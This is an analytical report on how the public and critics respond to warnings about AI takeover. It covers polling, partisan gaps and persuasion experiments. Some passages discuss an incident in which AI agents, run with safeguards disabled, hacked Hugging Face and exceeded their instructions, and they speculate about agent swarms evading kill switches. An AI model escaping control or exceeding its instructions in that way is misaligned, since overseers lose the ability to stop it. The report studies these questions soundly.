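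Coxon's argument may explain the difference. He largely asked people to take the danger seriously because the people building AI do. That argument relies on their testimony, so it's fair to ask whether they are honest and know what they are talking about. Those questions would be irrelevant to the five steps of the takeover argument, whose truth doesn't depend on who states them.

#### Are the witnesses honest?

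The three critics disagree about whether such warnings are meant to help the industry. Tenbarge thinks AI companies have often used apocalyptic warnings to build market hype, although she reports that some readers couldn't see how a company would benefit from saying its work might end humanity. Ball thinks Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, but that alarm can help the industry even if no one intends it to.

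The evidence about Coxon favours Ball. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Coxon left two months before he would have received his stock options. Drake Thomas, who still works at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up his own shares for a 1% better chance of survival. That is easy to say, but leaving before the options vest means giving up money. Even Trump found the executives' behaviour hard to explain as self-interest, asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

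#### Do they know what they are talking about?

Lambert defends Coxon's good faith, but he thinks that many employees of leading AI companies are out of touch and work with "a religious energy", and that this distorts their forecasts. He grants, though, that many of them predicted AI's progress better than he did.

Bode points out that AI researchers are not sociologists or historians. In his *Prospect* essay *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball goes further and argues that the industry has trained the public to treat its members as geniuses whose warnings nobody else can question. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to "how expertise is being constructed" in the news. This objection is strongest for the last step of the takeover argument, because people who train language models know a lot about what the models can do but have no special knowledge of whether governments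 would notice a threat or cooperate to stop it. It is weaker for the earlier steps, where the people who build and test the systems know things that outsiders don't.

#### Where is the evidence?

The critics' best argument was that the warnings lacked supporting detail. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the Hugging Face hack. Ball replied that anyone who followed the news could have cited it. Forlini, who takes the risk more seriously than Ball, also wanted documents, examples of negligence and suggestions for new laws. Nobody seems to have asked Hubinger how he arrived at 10%.

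A seven-post thread has little room for a full argument, though. Reports and books give the takeover argument at length, and readers who found Coxon's posts vague could have gone on to those. Hubinger's lack of a calculation is a good reason to treat his figure as a rough personal judgement, but not to replace it with zero.

#### The two objections about how AI works

Bode writes that Coxon expects software to gain "full human-level awareness", and that Hubinger gave a 10% chance that it "goes sentient" and kills everyone. Hubinger's post mentions neither awareness nor sentience, and the takeover argument requires neither. The scenario Bode rejects resembles a film plot. He accepts that criminals could use AI agents to make biological weapons or attack power grids, so he is much more worried about AI than his headline suggests.

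Ball's objection is more careful. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who explains that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left its agents a route to the internet. Ball argues that the AI was never out of control, because its operators could have switched it off at any time "had they been paying attention". That condition matters because OpenAI took a week to find out about the hack.

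In a television interview on 13 September, Coxon said that a kill switch would probably stop many AI systems for now, but that there are a lot of switches and a swarm of agents might spread across the internet. He and Ball therefore disagree more about the next few years than about the present.

Ball also argues that saying the agents went "rogue" shifts the blame from OpenAI to its software. An outside report that OpenAI commissioned described the agents as having "coordinators" and "recruiters", as if they were staff. Ball is right that people chose to run the test without proper security. But an incident can result from both a company's carelessness and an agent exceeding its instructions.

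Lambert made a more technical objection than any of the columnists. Coxon and Amodei were most afraid of AI that improves itself. Lambert accepts that AI already helps with AI research, but he expects smaller gains than they do, because people still have to decide how to use limited computing power, and current models are superhuman at some kinds of mathematics and programming but weak at intuition and creativity. He calls this "lossy self-improvement". If he is right, people will have more time to respond at each stage. His objection is about how quickly the first step of the takeover argument could come true, and researchers can test it by measuring how much faster AI progresses as it does more of the work.

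## How many people fear AI takeover, and has that changed?

Polls reach people who would never reply to a post on X. In 2026, several pollsters asked Americans whether AI might wipe out humanity, and the share who seemed worried ranged from 27% to 73%. Much of that spread comes from how the questions were worded.

Three polls came out soon after the September warnings. The London firm Public First began interviewing Americans for the news site Politico five days after Coxon's thread. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant, and 26% called it moderate. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age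 Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

Pollsters had asked similar questions before the warnings. In the spring, the polling company YouGov (2026) found that 45% of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a poll for the magazine *The Argument* in which 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely. Android Central reported that most people in an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo expected AI to destroy humanity one day.

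| Poll | Dates | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September 2026 | US adults | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| CBS News | Released 18 September 2026 | Americans | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most are worried |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | Level of risk that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
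| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered US voters | Likelihood of human extinction because of AI | 27% likely |
| YouGov | 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 US adult citizens | Concern that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 18% very concerned, 27% somewhat |
| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | Whether AI will destroy humanity one day | Most think it will |

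None of these questions measures fear of takeover exactly. A person might expect AI to rule over humans without killing them, or expect terrorists to kill everyone with a virus that AI helped them design. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% of respondents chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents, though many in the first group may fear both.

### What different questions measure

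Suppose Maria thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity this century. She could look worried in one poll and relaxed in the next without changing her mind.

| What the pollster asks | Maria's likely answer | Does she look worried? |
|---|---|---|
| Should reducing the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority? | Yes | Yes |
| How concerned are you that AI could threaten human survival? | Somewhat | Yes |
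| How big is the risk? | Moderate | Yes |
| Is extinction likely? | No | No |
| What is the probability? | 5% | Opinions will differ |
| What are the two most important issues? | The cost of living and health care | No |

In 2023, 59% of Rethink Priorities' American sample agreed with the CAIS statement, but a person can agree with it and still think extinction from AI is very unlikely.

"Concerned" can refer to how likely an event is or to how bad it would be. Many parents are concerned about kidnapping even though they know it is rare. "Moderate risk" is vague too, since it could mean 1% to one person and 40% to another. Asking for a probability avoids that problem, but some people who don't know may answer 50%.

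Two days after Coxon's thread, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked Britons whether this was a realistic or unrealistic prospect. This is a lower bar than asking whether it is likely, since Maria could reasonably call a 5% chance realistic.

The answer options also affect the results. In YouGov's spring poll, 18% said they were not sure how concerned they were. Leaving them out raises the share who were concerned from 45% to 54%. In Quinnipiac's poll, only about 2% gave no opinion. The two questions are also worded differently, and it is easier to be concerned that AI "could" threaten survival than that it "will" end the human race. So the gap between 45% in the spring and 73% in September is poor evidence that fear rose by 28 points.

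Even "likely" is a weaker answer in a poll than it sounds. In April 2023, YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction, and 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 25% said the same about an alien invasion. When YouGov (2025) asked people in August 2025 to pick up to three of the most likely causes from a list, almost nobody chose aliens.

| Threat | At least somewhat likely to end humanity (April 2023) | Among the three most likely causes (August 2025) |
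|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war or weapons | 70% | 55% |
| AI | 44% | 16% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 2% |

The two polls are more than two years apart, but real changes of opinion can't plausibly explain the drop for aliens. People can easily call a threat likely when they judge it on its own, but when they have to choose, they drop the threats they don't take very seriously. AI's share fell by nearly two thirds this way, whereas nuclear war's fell by about a fifth.

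People's answers can also be hard to reconcile. In the Yahoo poll, 61% thought it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. Most also expected AI to destroy humanity, so more than one in ten must have given both answers. The two answers could be consistent, because Carlsmith's version of the takeover argument doesn't require AI to be smarter than people at everything, and people might use AI to destroy themselves. But some respondents were probably agreeing with whatever sounded plausible.

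### Does AI come to mind without prompting?

In an older survey, the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, asked people to name the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. More than 90% did not mention AI, robots or anything similar. They typically named climate change, asteroids or pandemics.

The nearest recent equivalent is YouGov's list from August 2025, from which 16% picked AI. Seeing AI on a list reminds people of it, so this isn't good evidence that more people now think of AI on their own. Other YouGov results may show the effect of such a reminder. In February 2026, 41% of Americans said they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. A month later, 45% were concerned when the question named AI. Anyone who fears that AI will end humanity should also fear that a technology will, so the first figure should be at least as high as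 the second. The difference is small enough to be chance, but some people may not have thought of AI until YouGov mentioned it.

The low priority voters give AI is clearest in *The Argument*'s poll of registered voters, where 27% thought extinction from AI was likely but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Jain also reports that 25% of voters thought extinction was likely but didn't rank AI that highly. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction was likely and ranked AI in their top two, or roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, about 5% ranked AI in their top two. Rounding makes these figures approximate, but expecting AI to end humanity seems to have made almost no difference to whether voters considered AI a top issue.

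There are several possible explanations. Some people may think extinction is centuries away, or that no politician can prevent it. Others may have said "likely" without meaning it, as many people presumably did about aliens. Jain and his colleagues suggest that danger from AI stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives.

### How takeover ranks among worries about AI

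*What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports an October 2025 study of 403 Americans by Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning. Participants rated their concern about 16 possible problems from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). Misinformation ranked highest, followed in order by scams, AI-assisted control by authoritarian governments, and job losses.

Two of the sixteen come close to describing takeover. "Ceding of more and more control to AIs", which resembles scenarios where people lose control gradually, came seventh. Superintelligence, described in the study as an AI that far surpasses people and gains the power to shape civilisation, came thirteenth. It ranked below AI-generated work that people pass off as their own, and just above low-quality AI content online.

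Every problem except the possible suffering of AI itself averaged more than 2 ("somewhat concerned"), so a problem could rank low and still worry people. The averages in the middle of the list were so close that another sample could easily change their order, and only the top three clearly stood apart from the bottom twelve.

YouGov's spring poll also suggests that people worry more about a gradual loss of control than about extinction. 57% were very concerned about a decline in human oversight of decisions, and 18% about the end of the human race. Less oversight could mean something as ordinary as a bank letting software refuse a loan. Still, people who have never imagined a machine uprising may already dislike handing decisions to AI.

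Fear of extinction from AI doesn't always go with a dislike of AI in general. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 63% of frequent users of AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Yet frequent users are usually more positive about AI overall. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* topline report (2026), 29% of heavy users expected AI's effect on the United States to be negative, compared with 54% of non-users. Frequent users may think AI can do more, both good and bad. Polls on general attitudes to AI are therefore a poor way to measure how many people fear takeover.

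### Has fear grown?

Pollsters have to ask the same question more than once to find out whether opinion has changed. Our World in Data notes that most surveys of attitudes to AI cover only one point in time, and that comparable figures over many years are rare.

The longest series of these polls comes from the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation. It asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who are more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, according to Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). YouGov has asked its question about the end of the human race since 2023, and Quinnipiac has asked three times whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives.

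| Question | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited about AI | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| YouGov: concerned that AI will end the human race | | | 46%, then 43% | 36% | 43% | 45% |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good | | | | | 44% | 55%, then 53% |

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) shows that almost the whole rise in Pew's series happened between December 2022 and August 2023. Pew worded the question differently in 2021, so the 38% from December 2022 is a better starting point. ChatGPT had been out for two weeks at the start of that period, and the CAIS statement came out towards the end. Pew's question can't separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of ChatGPT, and people may have been worrying about homework or jobs.

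The total has stayed flat since 2023, but age groups have moved in opposite directions. Among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%.

Concern about extinction, by contrast, fell and then recovered. It was 46% in April 2023 and 43% that November, when YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) repeated the question. By late 2024 it had fallen to 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. It was back at 43% in YouGov's June 2025 poll and reached 45% in spring 2026. With samples of about 1,100, a difference of up to five points between two polls can easily be due to chance. The 2024 dip was therefore probably real, but concern in spring 2026 was no higher than three years earlier.

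Over the same period, AI had gone from writing school essays to finishing long programming tasks on its own. Until the spring of 2026, people's fear of extinction had not risen a great deal, which suggests that it wasn't following AI's abilities.

Other worries about AI did grow. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that the share expecting more harm than good was 11 points higher in Quinnipiac's March poll than in April 2025. Pew found that 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup (2026) found that the share expecting fewer jobs over the next ten years rose from 73% to 79% in one year. People's growing unease about AI before September seems to have been more about work than extinction.

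### Liberals and conservatives

The stable national figure may hide a political shift. In 2023, liberals (42%) and conservatives (45%) were about equally likely to fear that AI would end humanity. In September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* put the figures at 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives.

It is unclear whether the September warnings caused that rise, because the interviews may have ended before Coxon posted anything. YouGov numbers its articles roughly in order, and the article reporting the rise falls between one on a poll from the end of August and one about the British public's reaction to the warnings. The rise among liberals is also consistent with YouGov's spring poll. If liberals are about a quarter of American adults, a 19-point rise among them adds only about five points to the national figure, which is hard to detect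 in polls of this size.

Other polls suggest that a party gap was opening well before September. The table lists some of them in order. Their questions differ, so the sizes of the gaps can't be compared across rows, but the direction of each gap is informative.

| Date | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% |
| August 2025 | AI is among the three most likely causes of extinction | 12% | 18% |
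| February–March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% |
| February–March 2026 | AI's effect on the US will be negative | 45% | 38% |
| May 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 77% | 68% |
| 13–15 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) |
| 18–21 September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% |

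The first row comes from a Pew analysis, *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), which also reports that Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021. The August 2025 figures probably understate Democrats' fear of AI, because people could pick only three causes and 56% of Democrats picked climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. That October, Clearer Thinking found no link between people's politics and their overall concern about AI. Democrats were the more worried group in every 2026 poll in the table, including when YouGov (2026) asked in May about the pace of AI development.

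One possible reason is that the two groups respond to different messengers. The consultancy Engagious (2026) tested messages that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found these messages fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The test took place before Trump called the risk a "hoax", so his remark can't have caused the difference, though it may have widened it since.

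The last two rows don't establish that Trump's remark widened the gap. He made it on 14 September, in the middle of Politico's interviews, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported a much wider gap in a poll a few days later. But Politico's figures are for people who saw at least a moderate risk, and YouGov's are only for those who called the risks very serious. One poll also grouped people by how they had voted, and the other by party. To measure the effect of such a remark, a pollster would have to ask the same question before and after it.

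The parties are still closer on this than on many issues. In Politico's poll, 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

### Did the September warnings change opinion?

The best check is a question that the same pollster asked before and after the warnings. In March, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac they expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 53% said so at the end of September. So the warnings didn't make Americans noticeably gloomier about AI's effect on their daily lives.

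This doesn't rule out a rise in fear of extinction, because a person can think AI is useful at work and also that it might kill everyone. YouGov's headlines from September describe concern as rising quickly in the United States, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports a similar trend in Britain. Two weeks of frightening news could have contributed to any rise, but so could July's hack of Hugging Face, the news about AI in mathematics and fear for jobs. We can't tell from polls taken months apart how much each contributed.

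Following the same people over time would give better evidence. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same 1,241 people in early 2026 and again in the middle of the year. In the first survey, 42% of its sample expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 39% in the second, a difference that could be chance. Annenberg has a good record of what these people thought shortly before the warnings, so interviewing them again would show which of them changed their minds.

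It is also unclear whether any rise lasted into the winter. On 5 November, YouGov's *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026) repeated a general question that 46% of Americans had answered negatively in the spring. That question covers everything from deepfakes to medicine, so it can't show whether people still feared extinction two months after Coxon's thread. Pollsters would need to repeat their September questions word for word to find out. Nearly all these polls surveyed Americans, who had heard their president dispute the warnings, so opinion elsewhere may have changed differently.

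### Do people think the warnings are sincere?

About half of the people in Politico's poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say. About half as many (26%) thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important.

In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot, so trust doesn't explain why people reject the idea that these leaders are insincere about the danger. Many people must think the leaders are untrustworthy but sincere about it. That makes sense if they see the leaders as reckless, since someone can honestly believe that a product might kill everyone and still build it.

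### What do people want done?

Most Americans want AI companies to go more slowly, but how many want them to stop depends on the other options a poll offers. When Politico offered two options, 48% said that AI is "good enough" and that development should pause, while 31% wanted it to continue because of the benefits. When Quinnipiac offered four, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Many people who choose a pause over continuing would probably settle for a slowdown. CBS News similarly found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

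Support for rules is even broader. According to Quinnipiac, 86% of Americans want companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, and 91% think it's important for the country to establish guardrails. These majorities are so large that they must include many people who supported Trump.

This support predates September, and it doesn't depend on fear of extinction. In YouGov's spring poll, 75% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 45% were concerned about AI ending the human race, so at least 30% wanted more regulation without being concerned about extinction. Engagious found that people supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. One of these policies would require companies to have a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis.

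That makes sense, because many of the rules that might help prevent takeover would also help with fraud, privacy and unreliable products. So a politician who wants stricter rules doesn't need to persuade voters that AI might take over, and a vote for stricter rules is weak evidence that the voter fears takeover.

### Has the fear affected votes or protest?

*The Argument*'s poll suggests that, in early summer, fear of extinction had little effect on how Americans planned to vote. Only about 7% of those who thought extinction likely put AI among their top two issues, so not many of them can have been choosing a candidate because of it. The poll was taken three months before Coxon's thread, so it can't show how people voted in November.

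Jain warns that an issue can become important very suddenly, and gives abortion as an example. Before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, polls had found that doing so would be unpopular, but they gave little sign of how badly it would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections. In the discussion of the AI poll, his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make voters care about AI in the same way. Jain thinks anyone who claims to know the political consequences is lying.

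To measure how fear of AI takeover affected the 2026 elections, researchers would have to compare voters who feared it with similar voters who didn't. Counting votes for candidates who promised to regulate AI isn't enough, because those candidates also attracted people worried about jobs or electricity bills, and many people would have voted for the same party anyway.

People have acted on AI more visibly by opposing data centres. In Annenberg's surveys, the share who opposed new data centres in their own area rose from 49% to 61% in about four months. The rise was just as large among people who took part in both surveys, so a change in who answered can't explain it.

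Fear of takeover is unlikely to be the main reason opposition to data centres grew. Over the same four months, the share expecting AI to be bad for the country stayed level or fell slightly. Opposition also rose by 15 points among Republicans and 12 among Democrats, which doesn't look like the growing party gap over extinction. Local costs are a more likely reason. In Annenberg's first survey, 38% expected AI to have a bad effect on household utility bills, while 14% expected a good one.

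A protest against a data centre could still slow AI development, whatever the protesters' reasons. It also gives people something nearby to oppose, while those who fear takeover otherwise have no obvious place to protest. So a local campaign may attract a few people who fear takeover, along with many more who dislike the noise or the bills. Organisers could find out how many fear takeover by asking protesters why they joined.

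## Do people change their minds when they hear the argument?

Polls measure what people believe, but not what would change their minds. To find that out, researchers show people a warning about AI and compare their answers either with those of similar people who never saw it or with their own earlier answers. The first comparison is far more trustworthy, because anything else that affects the answers, such as that week's news, should affect both groups equally.

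### What alarming headlines do

The best evidence comes from three online experiments that Hoes and Gilardi ran in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. They preregistered each experiment, recording their hypotheses and methods before collecting any answers. The experiments took place in February (3,000 Americans), May (1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons) and June (4,800 Americans), and nobody took part twice.

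Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines, each with the opening lines of its story. One group's headlines presented AI as a catastrophic risk, another's covered harms that AI causes now, and the third's covered its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that one group's headlines wouldn't be better written than another's.

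Afterwards, people rated catastrophes, present harms and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI was capable of causing each one, how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened. The table shows how the catastrophic headlines changed some of these ratings. Bold marks the effects that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing 69 hypotheses. Without that correction, three or four would probably have looked significant by chance even if all 69 had been false.

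| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is capable of causing a catastrophe (1–5) | **+0.28** | | **+0.25** |
| AI is capable of causing present harms (1–5) | **+0.18** | | +0.12 |
| Present harms are likely (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Present harms would matter (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The catastrophic headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. The average answer rose by 0.28, as it would if 28 of every 100 readers chose an answer one step higher and the rest didn't change theirs. The effect is modest, but people had read only five headlines. When Hoes and Gilardi also used a 10-point scale in June, the rise was 0.31, which is smaller relative to the scale and could be due to chance.

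Even after reading about extinction, people still worried more about present harms. They thought AI was more capable of causing those harms and more likely to do so. Yet they thought a catastrophe would matter about as much as the present harms if it happened. Some may not have pictured every human being dying, which they would presumably have rated worse than a biased hiring program. Others may have given both a very high score on a scale that stops at 10.

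### What this does to the distraction argument

The experiments are strong evidence that a few catastrophic headlines about AI don't make ordinary readers care less about its present harms. Only one result in the table suggests otherwise, a fall of 0.42 in concern about present harms in May. That fall narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction, and the larger June experiment found a small rise instead. In February, the catastrophic headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing present harms.

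This is much weaker evidence about institutions. A voter can worry about extinction and deepfakes on the same day without worrying less about either, and respondents could rate every danger highly. A legislative committee that holds ten hearings a year and gives three of them to extinction has seven left for everything else. Space on a newspaper's front page and money in a foundation's budget are limited in the same way. Researchers could test the distraction argument in legislatures by sending briefings about extinction to randomly chosen legislators and counting how often they later ask about discrimination or fraud.

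In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. It could still distract from them in particular places, or after months of heavy coverage, which five headlines can't reproduce.

### Longer warnings

Headlines usually state a conclusion without arguing for it. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) instead gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI, and kept only people who passed a reading test. Afterwards, they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. The results on losing control of AI were inconclusive.

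The drop in faith in safety testing is less certain than it looks, because Hou and colleagues measured it with different questions before and after the reading. They did this to avoid repetition, and always used the two sets in the same order. If people tend to answer the second set more pessimistically, faith would appear to fall even if the articles had no effect. The result for the question about society is more reliable, because they asked it in the same words both times.

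Their main experiment bears on Philip Ball's complaint about calling AI agents "rogue". Another 718 people read neutral texts about AI that described either how models "think and make the decisions they do" or the mechanisms behind them. The human-like wording made little or no difference to people's fear of losing control, or to how they divided blame between users, developers and the AI. Such wording could still matter over years of exposure, or in a story about a real incident, but people who read a text once seem to be swayed by its claims rather than by human-like wording.

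### Articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory, which wants more people to know about the danger, tested the effect of real news items. In its *Paper Summary*, 500 American and Dutch participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, before and after reading an article or watching a video. Their average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos worked better than articles, and a CNN segment featuring Stephen Hawking worked especially well.

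In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory tried seven more items on 350 Americans, 50 for each item.

| Item | Share with some trust in the outlet | Rise in average estimate of extinction | Rise in concern (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 80% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| CNN, Stuart Russell | Over 80% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC, Gary Marcus | Over 80% | 9 points | 1.3 |
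| *The Economist* | Over 80% | About 8 points | 1.5 |
| Fox News video | 62% | About 8 points | 0.7 |
| *Time*, Barten and Yampolskiy | Over 80% | About 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News article | 55% | About 4 points | 0.9 |

The Observatory concluded that trusted outlets are more persuasive. The rises in concern fit that conclusion, but the estimates fit it poorly. The Fox News video did about as well as *The Economist*, and one *Time* article did no better than the Fox News article. The items also differed greatly in content. Yudkowsky's article demanded that people shut AI down, while the Fox News video covered the White House's response to concerns. To isolate the effect of trust, researchers would have to show people the same article under different outlets' names.

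### Why a control group matters

Everyone who answered the questions twice in the Observatory's tests saw a warning in between. After watching a video about extinction, someone who sees the same question again can easily guess which way the researchers expect their answer to move.

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports a poll by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. AI Impacts asked people how likely very advanced AI was to cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, showed them one of eleven short arguments, and asked again. It introduced all eleven as arguments that AI might threaten humanity, but one was a dummy containing only the claim that AI might contribute a great deal to making music.

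The dummy argument raised people's estimates more effectively than two of the real arguments, and only two arguments were rated more compelling. Overall, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. The real arguments raised estimates by an average of 1.3 percentage points, so any persuasive effect was hard to distinguish from noise. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for how compelling it was, then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

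The dummy argument's success means nobody can say how much of the Observatory's 6.8-point rise came from the warnings. But it doesn't prove that the rise was an illusion. AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy", and short written arguments may be less persuasive than a CNN video.

Asking people whether they have changed their minds is even less reliable. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot in which people spent about three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, and 79% reported being more concerned. Saying so takes little effort and may feel polite. When AI Impacts asked people for a number before and after, without asking about change, only a fifth gave a higher number the second time.

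### An evening at Harvard

The closest thing to a test of the full argument was an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026, where Nate Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes, the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for 35 minutes, raising common counterarguments, and then the audience asked questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report what 89 people thought before and after.

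The 89 participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 didn't change it. The share who strongly agreed with the CAIS statement rose from 73% to 85%.

The average is a better guide to how far the audience shifted than the more dramatic-sounding rise in the median, which Kestin and Soares report went from 50% to 70%. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of another. A few people crossing a boundary were enough to move it by 20 points.

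How much people moved depended heavily on how much they had already heard about the subject.

| Prior familiarity | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The table is consistent with two explanations. The argument may persuade people when they first hear it, while those who already know it hear little that could change their minds. Or newcomers may lack the knowledge to resist a good speaker. The fall among self-described experts is based on two people, so it could easily be chance. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that AI experts who knew least about AI safety were the least worried.

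The familiarity column has a further problem, because Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone who learned a lot that evening might decide they had known only "a little" before, while someone who heard nothing surprising might call themselves well informed. That alone could produce part of the pattern, and asking before the talk would have avoided the problem.

The audience was also very unusual. These people chose to attend a talk about a book with "everyone dies" in its title, and before Soares spoke they put the risk at about 50%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%, although that question didn't ask them to assume that companies would carry on unimpeded. About 180 people attended the Harvard talk, so roughly half are missing from the results, including 40 who answered only the first survey. There was no control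 group, such as an audience that heard a talk on something else. Soares, who wanted to persuade the audience, also co-wrote the paper on whether he had succeeded. Most of these weaknesses are noted in the paper, and they don't show that the figures are wrong, but an independent team should repeat the test.

Within those limits, the result is informative because 61% of people in a friendly audience kept their original view after hearing a leading advocate make the argument for an hour.

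### Hearing the other side

People rarely hear the takeover argument without objections, which can strongly affect whether it persuades them. In an early round of its poll, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates and seven raised them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose on average.

At Harvard, by contrast, Kestin raised counterarguments and estimates still went up. The audiences differed, but so did the order of the arguments. The counterarguments came last in the poll, while at Harvard Soares could answer them. A reader of the poll suggested printing a reply beneath each counterargument to see whether people would swing back or settle in the middle. That experiment would be cheap to run and would help show whether people were weighing the arguments or just following the last one they read.

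An appeal to expert opinion performed worst of all the arguments in the poll. This is surprising because campaigners rely on such appeals so much, as did Coxon's posts. The wording may explain the result. The argument mentioned experts who give extinction a substantial chance, "e.g. 5%", but participants' own estimates averaged 24%, so someone who had just answered 24% might reasonably lower their estimate after reading it. The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people building catastrophic tools. Arguments about dangerous new agents raised estimates less, even though agents are central to the takeover argument.

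Engagious found something similar in 2026, when it tried two scripts on groups of liberals and conservatives. The July script, which relied on AI executives' warnings, didn't convince conservatives. The August script told the story of the Hugging Face hack instead. Most participants hadn't heard of the hack, many were horrified, and they stopped dismissing catastrophic risks as implausible.

This is the closest anyone has come to testing an answer to the objection that AI takeover is science fiction. The result is only suggestive, because Engagious didn't assign people at random to the two scripts, gave no figures, and changed other things between rounds, such as having the August script admit that the danger sounded like Hollywood. But the explanation is plausible, because listeners have to trust an executive to accept the executive's warning, whereas they can judge a hack for themselves.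 The hack doesn't show that AI could take over, though, so a listener who went from calling takeover fiction to expecting it would have gone further than the evidence.

### Why belief doesn't become action

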